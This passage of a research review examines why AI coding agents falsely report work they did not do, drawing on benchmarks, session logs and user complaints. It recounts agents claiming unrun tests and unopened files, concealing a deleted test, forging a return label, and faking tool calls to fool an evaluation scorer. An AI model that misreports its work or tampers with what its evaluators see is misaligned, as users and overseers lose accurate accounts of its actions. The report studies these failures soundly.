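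The share of useful responses rose from 75% under the basic instruction to 99% under the contract, so the models did not avoid false claims by refusing to help. But every tool failed in this experiment too, and nobody tested whether the contract makes models doubt sound results. The models also had no plan of their own to mistake for a completed action, because they only read a short record of a failure and responded to it at once. OverclaimBench, the test by Smyth and colleagues, instead checks agents' reports against the work they did.

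## What logs and user complaints show about agents in real use

In controlled tests, experimenters choose the tasks and often arrange the failures, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents misreport ordinary work. Logs of real sessions are better evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used such logs to study whether agents' reports drift towards plans the agents did not carry out, which bears directly on the comparison with human memory.

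### Plans, actions and claims in 5,851 sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. It holds 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. A small language model picked out the steps each agent said it would take and the claims in its final report. Software then sorted every planned step, tool call and claim into one of six types: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE (running commands, tests or builds), NETWORK, ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists and helper agents) and OTHER.

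On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. The figure is low partly because the counting rule matched each claim to at most one action, so a claim to have updated seven files counted as a reference to one edit. A report with the median four claims, about a session with the median 59 actions, could therefore refer to at most 7% of those actions.

Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps in the 2,646 sessions that had both a log and a recoverable plan. A step counted as abandoned only if the log contained no action of the same type, so a planned test run counted as done if the agent ran any command. The true share could therefore be higher, but it could also be lower because the language model sometimes invented plans. In a hand check of 171 planned steps, 33 did not appear in what the agent had written.

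Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code later if the agent had departed from its plan than if it had followed it, so departing from the plan was not a sign of bad work.

### Measuring drift towards the plan

To measure how far an agent departed from its plan, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich look for the longest series of actions that appears in both the plan *P* and the log *L* in the same order, with or without other actions in between. If LCS(*P*, *L*) is the length of that series and |*P*| is the number of planned steps, then

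Divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

Divergence is 0 if the log contains the whole plan in order and 1 if it contains none of it. The score described earlier for the report *R*, which they call the repair index, can be written in the same way:

Repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

A positive score means the report fits the plan better than it fits the log. The name comes from the idea that such a report repairs the mismatch between what the agent planned and what it did.

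Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests (READ, WRITE, EXECUTE). It reads the file, edits it and reads it again (READ, WRITE, READ), then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests (WRITE, EXECUTE). The log contains two of the three planned steps in order, so divergence is 1/3. Both of the reported actions are in the plan and one of the two is in the log, so the repair index is 1 − 1/2 = +0.5.

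Only 2,327 sessions had a plan, a log and a report to compare. Reports in these sessions did not generally favour the plan. The median repair index was zero, and 38.7% of sessions had a positive score. But the index rose by about 0.08 on average for each 0.1 increase in divergence (*b* = 0.771), and the rank correlation between the two was 0.548. Where agents had departed furthest from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log.

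The last of the seven predictions describes this pattern and has more field evidence than any of the others. Whether the pattern shows agents drawing on their plans depends on how much of it the formulas would produce anyway.

### Would the index rise anyway?

Part of the relationship follows from the definitions. The repair index cannot be positive if the agent carried out its whole plan in order. More generally, every reported action that fits the plan also fits the log, unless it matches a planned step missing from the log. The number of missing steps is |*P*| × divergence, so the index cannot exceed |*P*| × divergence / |*R*|. In the worked case the limit is 3 × 1/3 ÷ 2 = 0.5, which equals the report's score.

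When the limit on scores rises, scores can rise too, but they don't have to. The table below shows three invented sessions with the same plan (READ, WRITE, EXECUTE) and two ways of writing the report. One agent ends every job by reporting "READ, WRITE, EXECUTE", whatever it planned or did. The other lists exactly what it did.

| Log | Divergence | Repair index, same report every time | Repair index, exact report |
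|---|---|---|---|
| READ, WRITE, EXECUTE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| READ, WRITE, READ | 0.33 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| READ, READ, READ | 0.67 | +0.67 | −0.67 |

When reports are exact, the index falls as divergence rises. The increase that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found is therefore not automatic, and it is hard to reconcile with accurate reports. But the agent that always writes the same report produces a perfect increase without consulting its plan. An agent that filled gaps from the usual programming routine would produce a similar increase, because most plans follow that routine. So the index can't be used to distinguish a plan mistaken for a completed action from a step supplied by general knowledge.

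Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked whether the lengths of the three sequences could explain the result. Controlling for length reduced *b* only from 0.771 to 0.731, so long plans or short reports probably did not create the relationship by themselves. But the control does not remove the rising limit, which still increases with divergence when the lengths are fixed. It also cannot distinguish the two agents in the table, whose plans, logs and reports all contain three actions.

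Sorting errors could produce the same pattern. The software classified tool calls by the tool or command used, and plans and claims by their wording. For example, an agent might say it will "check the tests", run them, and report that it "checked the tests". If the software classifies "check" as READ and the command as EXECUTE, divergence and the repair index will both be 1, the maximum, even though the agent followed its plan and reported it truthfully. Nobody has measured how common such mismatches are.

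A useful check would be to swap reports between sessions with sequences of similar length and recalculate the index. If the index still rose as steeply with divergence, the relationship would not depend on agents drawing on their own plans.

The sample also limits the result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich excluded more than half of the 5,851 sessions, mostly for lack of a recoverable plan, and agents that write plans may report differently from agents that don't. The recoverable plans are also uncertain. In 535 sessions, the researchers combined plans the agent had stated in prose with plans from its task list. The two agreed poorly, partly because task lists tended to cover the whole job while prose plans covered the next few steps.

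### Claims checked by hand

The study also used a language model to judge whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not classify. A person judged 99 of these claims without seeing the model's verdicts and found support for 36, while the model found support for 66. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support.

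The 63 claims that the person rejected are more useful as examples than for improving the estimate, because the sample left out the easier claims and deliberately covered each of the model's possible verdicts. Besides the agent that reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files, another reported "Created PR #117" (a PR, or pull request, is a proposal to add changes to a project). The log showed that agent inspecting an automated test run and some configuration files, but no command that created a pull request. Another agent said it had pushed its changes to the shared server, but it had only listed them. Others gave figures, such as "modified 39 files", that nothing in the log could confirm.

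Testing, pushing and opening a pull request are normal ways to finish a programming job, so these cases fit the idea that agents fill in usual steps. They are also the steps a user most wants to hear about, which could also explain why agents report them. A few published examples aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

The repair index would probably miss the "All tests pass" case, because the agent searched with shell commands, which count as EXECUTE just as test runs do.

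### How common inaccurate reports are

Other researchers have counted inaccurate reports more directly. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 programming sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected complaints from Reddit for *Babysitting AI Agents*. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared agents' descriptions of pull requests with the code. Yang and colleagues studied claims that users had challenged and also checked reports from randomly chosen sessions. Their figures range from 1.7% to 37%, largely because they are percentages of different things.

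| Study | What it counted | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% | 435 reports, one per session |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-reports | 22.6% | 16,118 episodes that developers objected to |
| Mittal and colleagues | Agents misreporting what they did | 10.3% | 6,623 complaints in 4,367 Reddit posts |
| Gong and colleagues | Descriptions that clearly did not match the code | 1.7% | 23,247 pull requests |

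The first figure comes closest to measuring how often a report contains something wrong. It includes any unsupported claim about the work, such as a claim that a fix works, so it is not the rate at which agents report actions they didn't take. False reports of actions were rare among the 339 claims that users had challenged, but they may be more common in the random sample, because users notice a broken feature more easily than a test run that never happened.

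In 28 of the 339 challenged claims (8.3%), the agent assigned real work or information to the wrong source, object or version. One agent reported that a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version. Another said that a fix was "already on that PR", although the pull request had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed. These cases look more like source misattribution than the invented test runs do, because the agent had a real result and gave it the wrong origin. However, the agent may never have checked which version the result belonged to.

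Tang and colleagues' 22.6% is a share of episodes, not of sessions or reports, and an episode could belong to several categories. Inaccurate self-reports include claims about actions the agent never performed, but many are premature claims of success. In one example, an agent said all ten parts of a task were complete, and the developer immediately ran into an error because a database column was missing.

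The study probably misses many false claims of action. An episode counted only if the developer objected in the conversation, and developers can't object to a problem they never discover. A second check then removed episodes that the available evidence didn't establish, including about 4,900 rejected because the agent might have done the task in tool calls that the chat log didn't show. Some of these were presumably false alarms, but others may have been false claims of action.

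Inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of episodes per user message fell, so the growing share does not mean that agents' reports became less accurate. Sessions with agents that run in a command-line window also became more common over the period, and inaccurate self-reports made up a larger share of episodes in those sessions (27%) than in sessions with agents built into a code editor (20%). When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either.

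The Reddit complaints come from 163,487 posts in eight communities, mostly about programming. A language model found 679 passages describing what Mittal and colleagues call execution misrepresentation, the fourth most common of their 23 types of failure. In one case, an agent reported changing all 15 files, but the user discovered that it had left one unchanged. This resembles a failure of output monitoring, but the error would look the same if the agent had rounded 14 up to 15.

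What users remember affects what they complain about. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall something that had gone wrong with an agent, and only about half described a specific failure of the kind under study. When the same people read descriptions of particular failures, they recognised many more. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often people complained about a failure on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it (rank correlation 0.031). Participants considered execution misrepresentation relatively serious and hard to notice, so complaints may underestimate it in particular.

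Gong and colleagues scored descriptions automatically, using clues such as whether a description mentions tests when no test file changed. In a hand-labelled sample, the score caught just over half of the clear mismatches, so the true rate is probably higher than 1.7%. They also classified by hand 432 descriptions that wholly or partly failed to match the code. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was claiming changes that weren't in the code.

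Some mismatches may have nothing to do with memory. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for pull requests that contain no changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent writes the description before doing the work and never updates it, readers find a plan where they expect a report. The rate of clear mismatches varied from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. This large difference suggests that product design matters, though the agents also worked on different projects.

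These studies support one another less than independent studies would, because they share data. Yang and colleagues took all of their sessions from SWE-chat, as did Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of theirs from it. Yang and colleagues also started from Tang and colleagues' labels to find their 339 challenged claims.

### What agents can answer but do not report

If agents report their work poorly because they lose track of it, they should also answer questions about it poorly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, using 37 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects. The sessions followed a script, so they are not records of ordinary use. The agent had to investigate the bug, fix it, test the fix and then assess any remaining risk. After each stage, the researchers copied the session and asked the agent about the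 state of the work in the copy, so that the questions didn't affect the original.

| Who answered | Accuracy on 4,799 questions |
|---|---|
| The agent itself | 93.6% |
| A model that read the full record | 92.7% |
| A model that read everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| A model that read only the user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |

In one session, an agent fixing Django, a framework for building websites, found that its change could cause a server error when some users changed their password and then visited from another device. This risk appeared in the execution record, but a model reading only the reports could not work out what would trigger the error. Two people who examined a sample judged that most of the missing information concerned things the reports had mentioned without enough detail.

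The reports left out more than their length required. When a model with access to the full record rewrote them at about the same length, readers' accuracy rose from 67% to 75% on the subset that Xu and colleagues tested. The reports were also incomplete when the work had succeeded. In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, reading the full record still gave an advantage of 35 percentage points at the final stage, even though the agent had just been told to assess the remaining risk.

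Xu and colleagues kept only questions that the full record helped to answer and that the task description did not fully answer, so the 52.0% is not the share of all facts that the reports conveyed. One model wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading, but a separate pipeline built on another model produced a similar gap of 40 points.

Forgetting explains little of what was missing from the reports in these sessions, because the agents could give the information when asked. However, this is evidence about omissions, such as leaving out a risk, and not about agents claiming to have done things they didn't do. The questions also came from facts in the record, so they are a weak test of whether an agent notices that it skipped a step.

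### Why logs leave the cause open

A false claim looks the same in a log whether it came from the agent's plan, the usual routine or what training rewarded. Tang and colleagues tried to assign a cause to each episode from the conversation, and 48% of the cause labels they gave inaccurate self-reports were "cannot determine". They suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, but their data don't test this.

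They attributed only 4.3% of all episodes to lost context, a label they used when an agent contradicted something established earlier in the conversation. An agent that confuses a planned test run with a real one doesn't contradict anything the user can see, so the low figure is weak evidence against explanations based on memory.

Comparing sessions can't show whether a dropped plan influenced a report either, because agents don't drop plans at random. They may drop them when a task turns out to be hard, a tool fails or the user changes the request, and any of these could make a report worse on its own. A list of tool calls also doesn't show how much of the record was still in the model's prompt when it wrote the report. The model's reasoning might offer clues, but only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning, and half of those passages were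 no longer than 40 characters.

Sessions that ended in a false claim could still supply realistic transcripts for the experiment proposed earlier, in which a model writes the final report with the skipped step either left in the plan or removed from it.

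## Are these memory errors or rewarded exaggeration?

An agent that reports tests it never ran may have lost track of its work, or training may have taught it to write reports that look successful. It is hard to tell which from logs, partly because users stop, redirect and interrupt the agents. OverclaimBench avoids these interventions by giving agents long but feasible tasks and leaving them alone until they report.

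### Reviews of files that nobody opened

Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five reviewing tasks. Two involved documents: the agent had to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief in one and check a collection of mathematical proofs in the other. The other three were code reviews, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The prompts also asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the code reviews, so there were 1,140 runs.

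A file counted as opened if a tool returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient measure, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. A language model compared each finished review with the list of files the agent had opened. In 80.4% of the 774 incomplete runs, the review was misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention that it had left files unopened.

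| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Skipped reading accounts for most of this difference. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen every line needed to spot it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), but they had warned their users that the review was incomplete.

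These rates come from demanding tasks. Simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so Smyth and colleagues made the collections larger and spread the evidence across files. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

In a further 1,200 runs with six models, agents either had to hand part of the work to helper agents or were not allowed to. With helpers, agents opened an average of 97.3% of the files instead of 86.9%, and reported 69.6% of the planted defects instead of 49.9%. But they were no more candid about the reviews that remained incomplete, admitting the gap in about 19% of them without helpers and 6% with helpers.

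However, fewer reviews were incomplete when the main agent had helpers, so misleading reviews fell from about 46% of all runs to 31%. The main agent may also have had less chance to notice a gap, since it depends on what its helpers tell it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on helpers' claims without checking them.

### How training could reward a false report

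After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by scoring its attempts at tasks and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't check everything the model did, a report that claims a full review may score higher than one that admits a gap. This does little harm on easy tasks, because the model can do the work and report it truthfully. Long, tedious tasks take much more effort to complete, but no more effort to claim as complete.

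This explanation became prominent with o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. In April of that year, the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version. Smyth and colleagues cite the investigation as evidence that agents claim actions they never took. They write that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI also reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

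OpenAI was in a better position than outsiders to know how it had trained o3. But its remedy's success doesn't prove its diagnosis, because rewarding admissions could reduce false claims whatever their cause. The remedy also didn't fully carry over to later models. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench, all released after the remedy, falsely claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6% of them.

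Other evidence also suggests that training can produce empty assurances of success. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict what tools would return to an agent began adding assurances of success to its predictions. These assurances raised its scores from an automated judge without making the predictions more accurate. Yang and colleagues also mention an assistant, trained by a method called SALMON, that began ending its answers by calling them helpful or perfect. How much such persuasion raises scores depends on the grader. In another test they cite, fixed persuasive responses with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

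Smyth and colleagues offer two interpretations of their results. One is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. Here the grader could not distinguish a finished review from a convincing claim of one, so training favoured the claim. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns an objective that matches the intended one during training but departs from it later. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did what it reported, training would not have distinguished "finish the review" from "report a finished review", and the difference would appear only when the work became more demanding.

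They did not test whether either process causes overclaiming. If specification gaming is the cause, training rewarded false reports. Goal misgeneralisation could cause overclaiming even if the model never made a false report in training, so a developer who searched the training records for rewarded falsehoods might find none.

### Studies that treat false reports as deception

Some researchers go further and call such reports deceptive. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, describe agents that could not download a file, invented its contents, saved them to disk and reported success. The researchers call this "upward deception", by analogy with an employee who hides failures from a manager.

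*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music services. It included 477 versions of these tasks, each putting the agent under some pressure, such as a conflicting order from an authority or a corrupted file. In one task, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user that it was unreadable. Another wrote a fake return label, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task.

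This case is hard to explain as a memory error, because a person who wrongly remembers posting a letter does not forge the letter first. The scores also show how a grader that checked only task completion could reward the behaviour, although this experiment involved no training.

The rate of judged deception ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But OverclaimBench found Opus 5 misleading in most of its incomplete reviews. The same model can evidently report a failed tool call honestly and still exaggerate how much it read.

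"Deception" in AgentDecept does not imply intent. Zhang and colleagues sorted the cases into falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment and equivocation. They required evidence that the agent already knew of the problem before counting a case as concealment or equivocation. For falsification, the log only had to contradict the claim, so an honest mistake about a past action could have counted. About 83% of the cases they could classify were falsification.

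SPADE-Bench, a 2026 test by Bu and colleagues, has a similar limitation. Smyth and colleagues say it scores how far an agent's tool calls diverge from its declared plan, under added pressure and with simulated tools. The divergence could be deception, but the agent could also have changed its plan for a good reason or mistaken a planned step for a completed one.

AgentDecept's examples of false reports are stronger than its evidence about what causes them. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after an early notice from an authority. When they delayed the notice by two turns, the deception rate fell from 24 of 24 to 12 of 23. But they had chosen these tasks because the model had deceived the user on them, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean, which also complicates studies of imagination inflation.

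### Whether models know that their reports mislead

In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, a post about OverclaimBench, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ask whether models know that their responses are misleading. By design, their measure does not answer this question.

A model's written reasoning provides more direct evidence. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, reports that about 2% of 8,600 real programming sessions contained a severe case of misrepresented success. In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests and deleted one that kept failing. The agent noted the deletion in its reasoning, adding that "most of the core functionality remains intact", but its summary then said that the tests had been converted. Forgetting can't explain the omission, because the agent had written about the deletion a few lines earlier.

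Halstead and Westover found something similar in o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. When given tasks it couldn't do, such as working through a program by hand exactly as written, the model sometimes claimed to have done them, and its reasoning often showed that it knew it hadn't. They point out that without visible reasoning, the same false claim could be a hallucination, an attempt to please or a deliberate deception.

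Such examples show that some false reports are knowing, at least in the sense that the model had just written down the truth. They do not show how many are, because knowledge is easy to recognise when the reasoning mentions a skipped step, while an agent that never noticed the omission writes nothing about it that could be quoted.

Measuring a model's internal activity might eventually help distinguish memory errors from rewarded exaggeration. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect false reports from the activity of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed other agents' transcripts. On Gemini transcripts, the falsification probe scored a false report higher than an honest one about 98% of the time. With the threshold set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 57% of the false reports. Because the probe used GLM's activity, the result suggests that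 a model reading a transcript can detect a mismatch between the report and the agent's actions, but it is no evidence that Gemini detected the mismatch when it wrote the report.

In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Yudkowsky (2026) suggests that the part of an AI system that talks to users may not control the part that does the work. He compares the part that talks to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who sincerely reassured the Soviet government and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. On this view, a false report could be sincere even though the system as a whole had the relevant information.

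The comparison fits less well when an agent reports on a session that is still in its prompt, because the agent can read its tool calls as it writes, while the ambassador had no access to the army's orders. The agents that Xu and colleagues questioned about their bug fixes could also accurately describe what they had done, at least when asked.

### How a false report can arise without a motive

An agent can also falsely report that it finished a task because such reports usually describe finished work. Most published accounts of code reviews describe completed reviews, so a model that has learned from them will tend to write that it examined all the files. The older agents that invented weather reports before their tools had run made much the same error, which didn't require a reward for exaggeration.

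The best evidence for this in OverclaimBench comes from cases where the agent did read the file. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. The model approved the proof but restated the faulty step in its correct form, replacing a weak condition in the file with the stronger one from the standard argument, and didn't mention the change. It also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any.

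Bartlett's readers changed a canoe to a boat in much the same way, replacing something unfamiliar with something they knew. But they were writing from memory, while the model had the proof in its prompt, so its error looks more like misreading than forgetting. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. Reward may also have played a part, since the model claimed to have checked the proof line by line, which made its work sound more thorough.

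Goal misgeneralisation is close to this explanation. A model that has always finished its work before reporting has learned, in effect, that a report of success comes at the end. A misplaced goal and a habit of completing a familiar sequence would both lead it to report success when the work is unfinished. The two would differ if the agent took extra steps to protect the claim, as the agent that forged the return label did.

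### Combining the two causes

Both causes may operate at once, and the guessing model described earlier can be extended to show how. Suppose the agent recognises every step of its plan. Let *d* be the probability that it correctly establishes from its records whether it carried out a step, and *a* the probability that it claims the step when it has not established this. Add a third probability, *r*, that it claims a step even after establishing that it skipped it. Then

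P(claims a skipped step) = *dr* + (1 − *d*)*a*

P(denies a completed step) = (1 − *d*)(1 − *a*)

In a pure memory error, *r* is zero. Reward can raise *a*, so that the agent assumes it did a step when it is unsure, or raise *r*, so that the agent misreports what it has established. The table shows three invented agents that all claim to have done 53% of the steps they skipped. The last column assumes that someone shows the agent the record so clearly that *d* rises to 1.

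| Agent | *d* | *a* | *r* | Skipped steps claimed | Completed steps denied | Skipped steps claimed with the record in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error only | 0.34 | 0.8 | 0 | 53% | 13% | 0% |
| Misreporting only | 1 | – | 0.53 | 53% | 0% | 53% |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 53% | 10% | 26% |

The last two columns distinguish these agents, which a count of false claims cannot do. Putting the record in view is the better test, because a lack of denials would not show that an agent was misreporting what it knew. An agent that always filled gaps with "done" would have an *a* of 1 and also never deny its own work, but its false claims would disappear once it used the record.

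### How the evidence scores on each test

| Test | Memory error predicts | Reward predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | Some real work goes unclaimed or to others | Errors flatter the agent | Leans towards reward, but few studies could detect the opposite error |
| Record in view | False claims largely disappear | Some survive | Against forgetting; undecided on failure to use the record |
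| What the grader can see | Little effect | Fewer false claims when someone can check them | Suggestive cases, no direct comparison |
| Planned but unflattering steps | Agents falsely claim these too | Agents do not claim them | Not tested |
| Before and after reward training | Little change | False claims increase | Not tested |

"Not tested" here refers to the studies discussed in this report.

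Yang and colleagues classified 339 false or unsupported claims, of which 69.3% overstated the success of the work. Even the claims that attributed real work to the wrong place tended to make the job look more complete. For example, one agent edited a list on a settings page but reported the change as if it had edited the card the user asked about. Some errors went the other way. One agent reported fourteen pending items when there were ten, which overstated the remaining work.

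These figures come from claims that users challenged, and users have little reason to challenge an agent for understating what it did. OverclaimBench also misses this error, because it gives the same label to every run that opened all the files, even if the agent wrongly said it had skipped some. Yet people confuse their own actions with others' about equally often in each direction, and the models in Ranjan and colleagues' word test often attributed their own words to someone else. A fair test would ask agents about each step separately, including steps they completed and steps their helpers completed, and count both overclaims and underclaims.

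All the input files in OverclaimBench fit within every model's context window. The security audit files came to 17,381 tokens, or 3.5% of the smallest window. The proof review files took up the most space, at 76%, and the agent's reasoning and output also use space, so transcripts for that task may not always have stayed complete in the window. For the other tasks, a full context window is unlikely to explain the errors in the agents' reports.

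Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If agents made these false claims because they failed to notice skipped files, much as people fail to notice a missing step, the claims should be more common when only a few files were missing. An agent that had read so little of the material could hardly have miscounted, but it could have written the usual closing sentence without checking the record.

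Session length doesn't support forgetting as an explanation either. Zhang and colleagues found that longer sessions did not consistently contain more deception, although the longer sessions also involved different tasks and models.

In other experiments, instructing the model to give evidence or state whether a tool had failed removed most false claims. We would expect this if the claims were memory errors, but the instructions also made clear that an admission was acceptable, which could weaken the effect of reward. In a cleaner test, software would list which files the agent had and had not opened just before it reports, without asking for candour. If the agent still made false claims, they would be hard to attribute to memory.

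In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the incident by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that agents expecting the scorer to inspect their transcripts had tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Those agents were adapting to what they thought the scorer could see, which a memory error would not explain. However, they were also trying to outwit an evaluation, so their behaviour may differ from that of an agent reviewing a user's files.

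A study by Xinya Du, described in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026), comes closer to the necessary design. Du gave Claude Code the same programming tasks in 855 sessions, but told it in some that no human would review the code and in others that a senior engineer would check every line. Du scored the code rather than the agent's account of it, so the study does not measure false reports. OverclaimBench could use the same method by telling half of the agents in advance that software would compare their reports with their logs.

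A drop in false claims when an agent expects an inspection would not by itself show whether the earlier claims were memory errors or exaggeration. People check their memories more carefully when a mistake would be serious, and the agent might likewise go back over its record. Its transcript would help to distinguish the two explanations. An agent that reopened the file list before correcting its report may have needed the reminder, while one that corrected it without looking probably had the information already.

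Suppose a user asks an agent not to restart a live server unless it has to. The agent plans a restart, then finds a way to avoid it. If agents mistake plans for completed actions, some should report a restart that never happened. Rewarded exaggeration should not produce that report, because the restart would count against the agent. In Bücken and colleagues' experiment, students who had repeated a false admission often came to believe it, so people make errors that bring them no credit. If an agent falsely admitted to an unwanted action, that would be good evidence that rewarded exaggeration is not the whole explanation.

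The most direct way to test the reward explanation would be to save versions of one model before, during and after training with graders, then have each version write the final report from the same transcripts. If the earliest version already reported skipped steps as done, general knowledge of how reports usually end would be enough to produce the error. If these false claims became more common during training, and increased more with graders that saw only the report than with graders that saw the whole transcript, reward would be at least part of the cause. Because the earliest versions may be poor at writing reports, the experimenter would also need to compare how often each version reported steps the agent had carried out.
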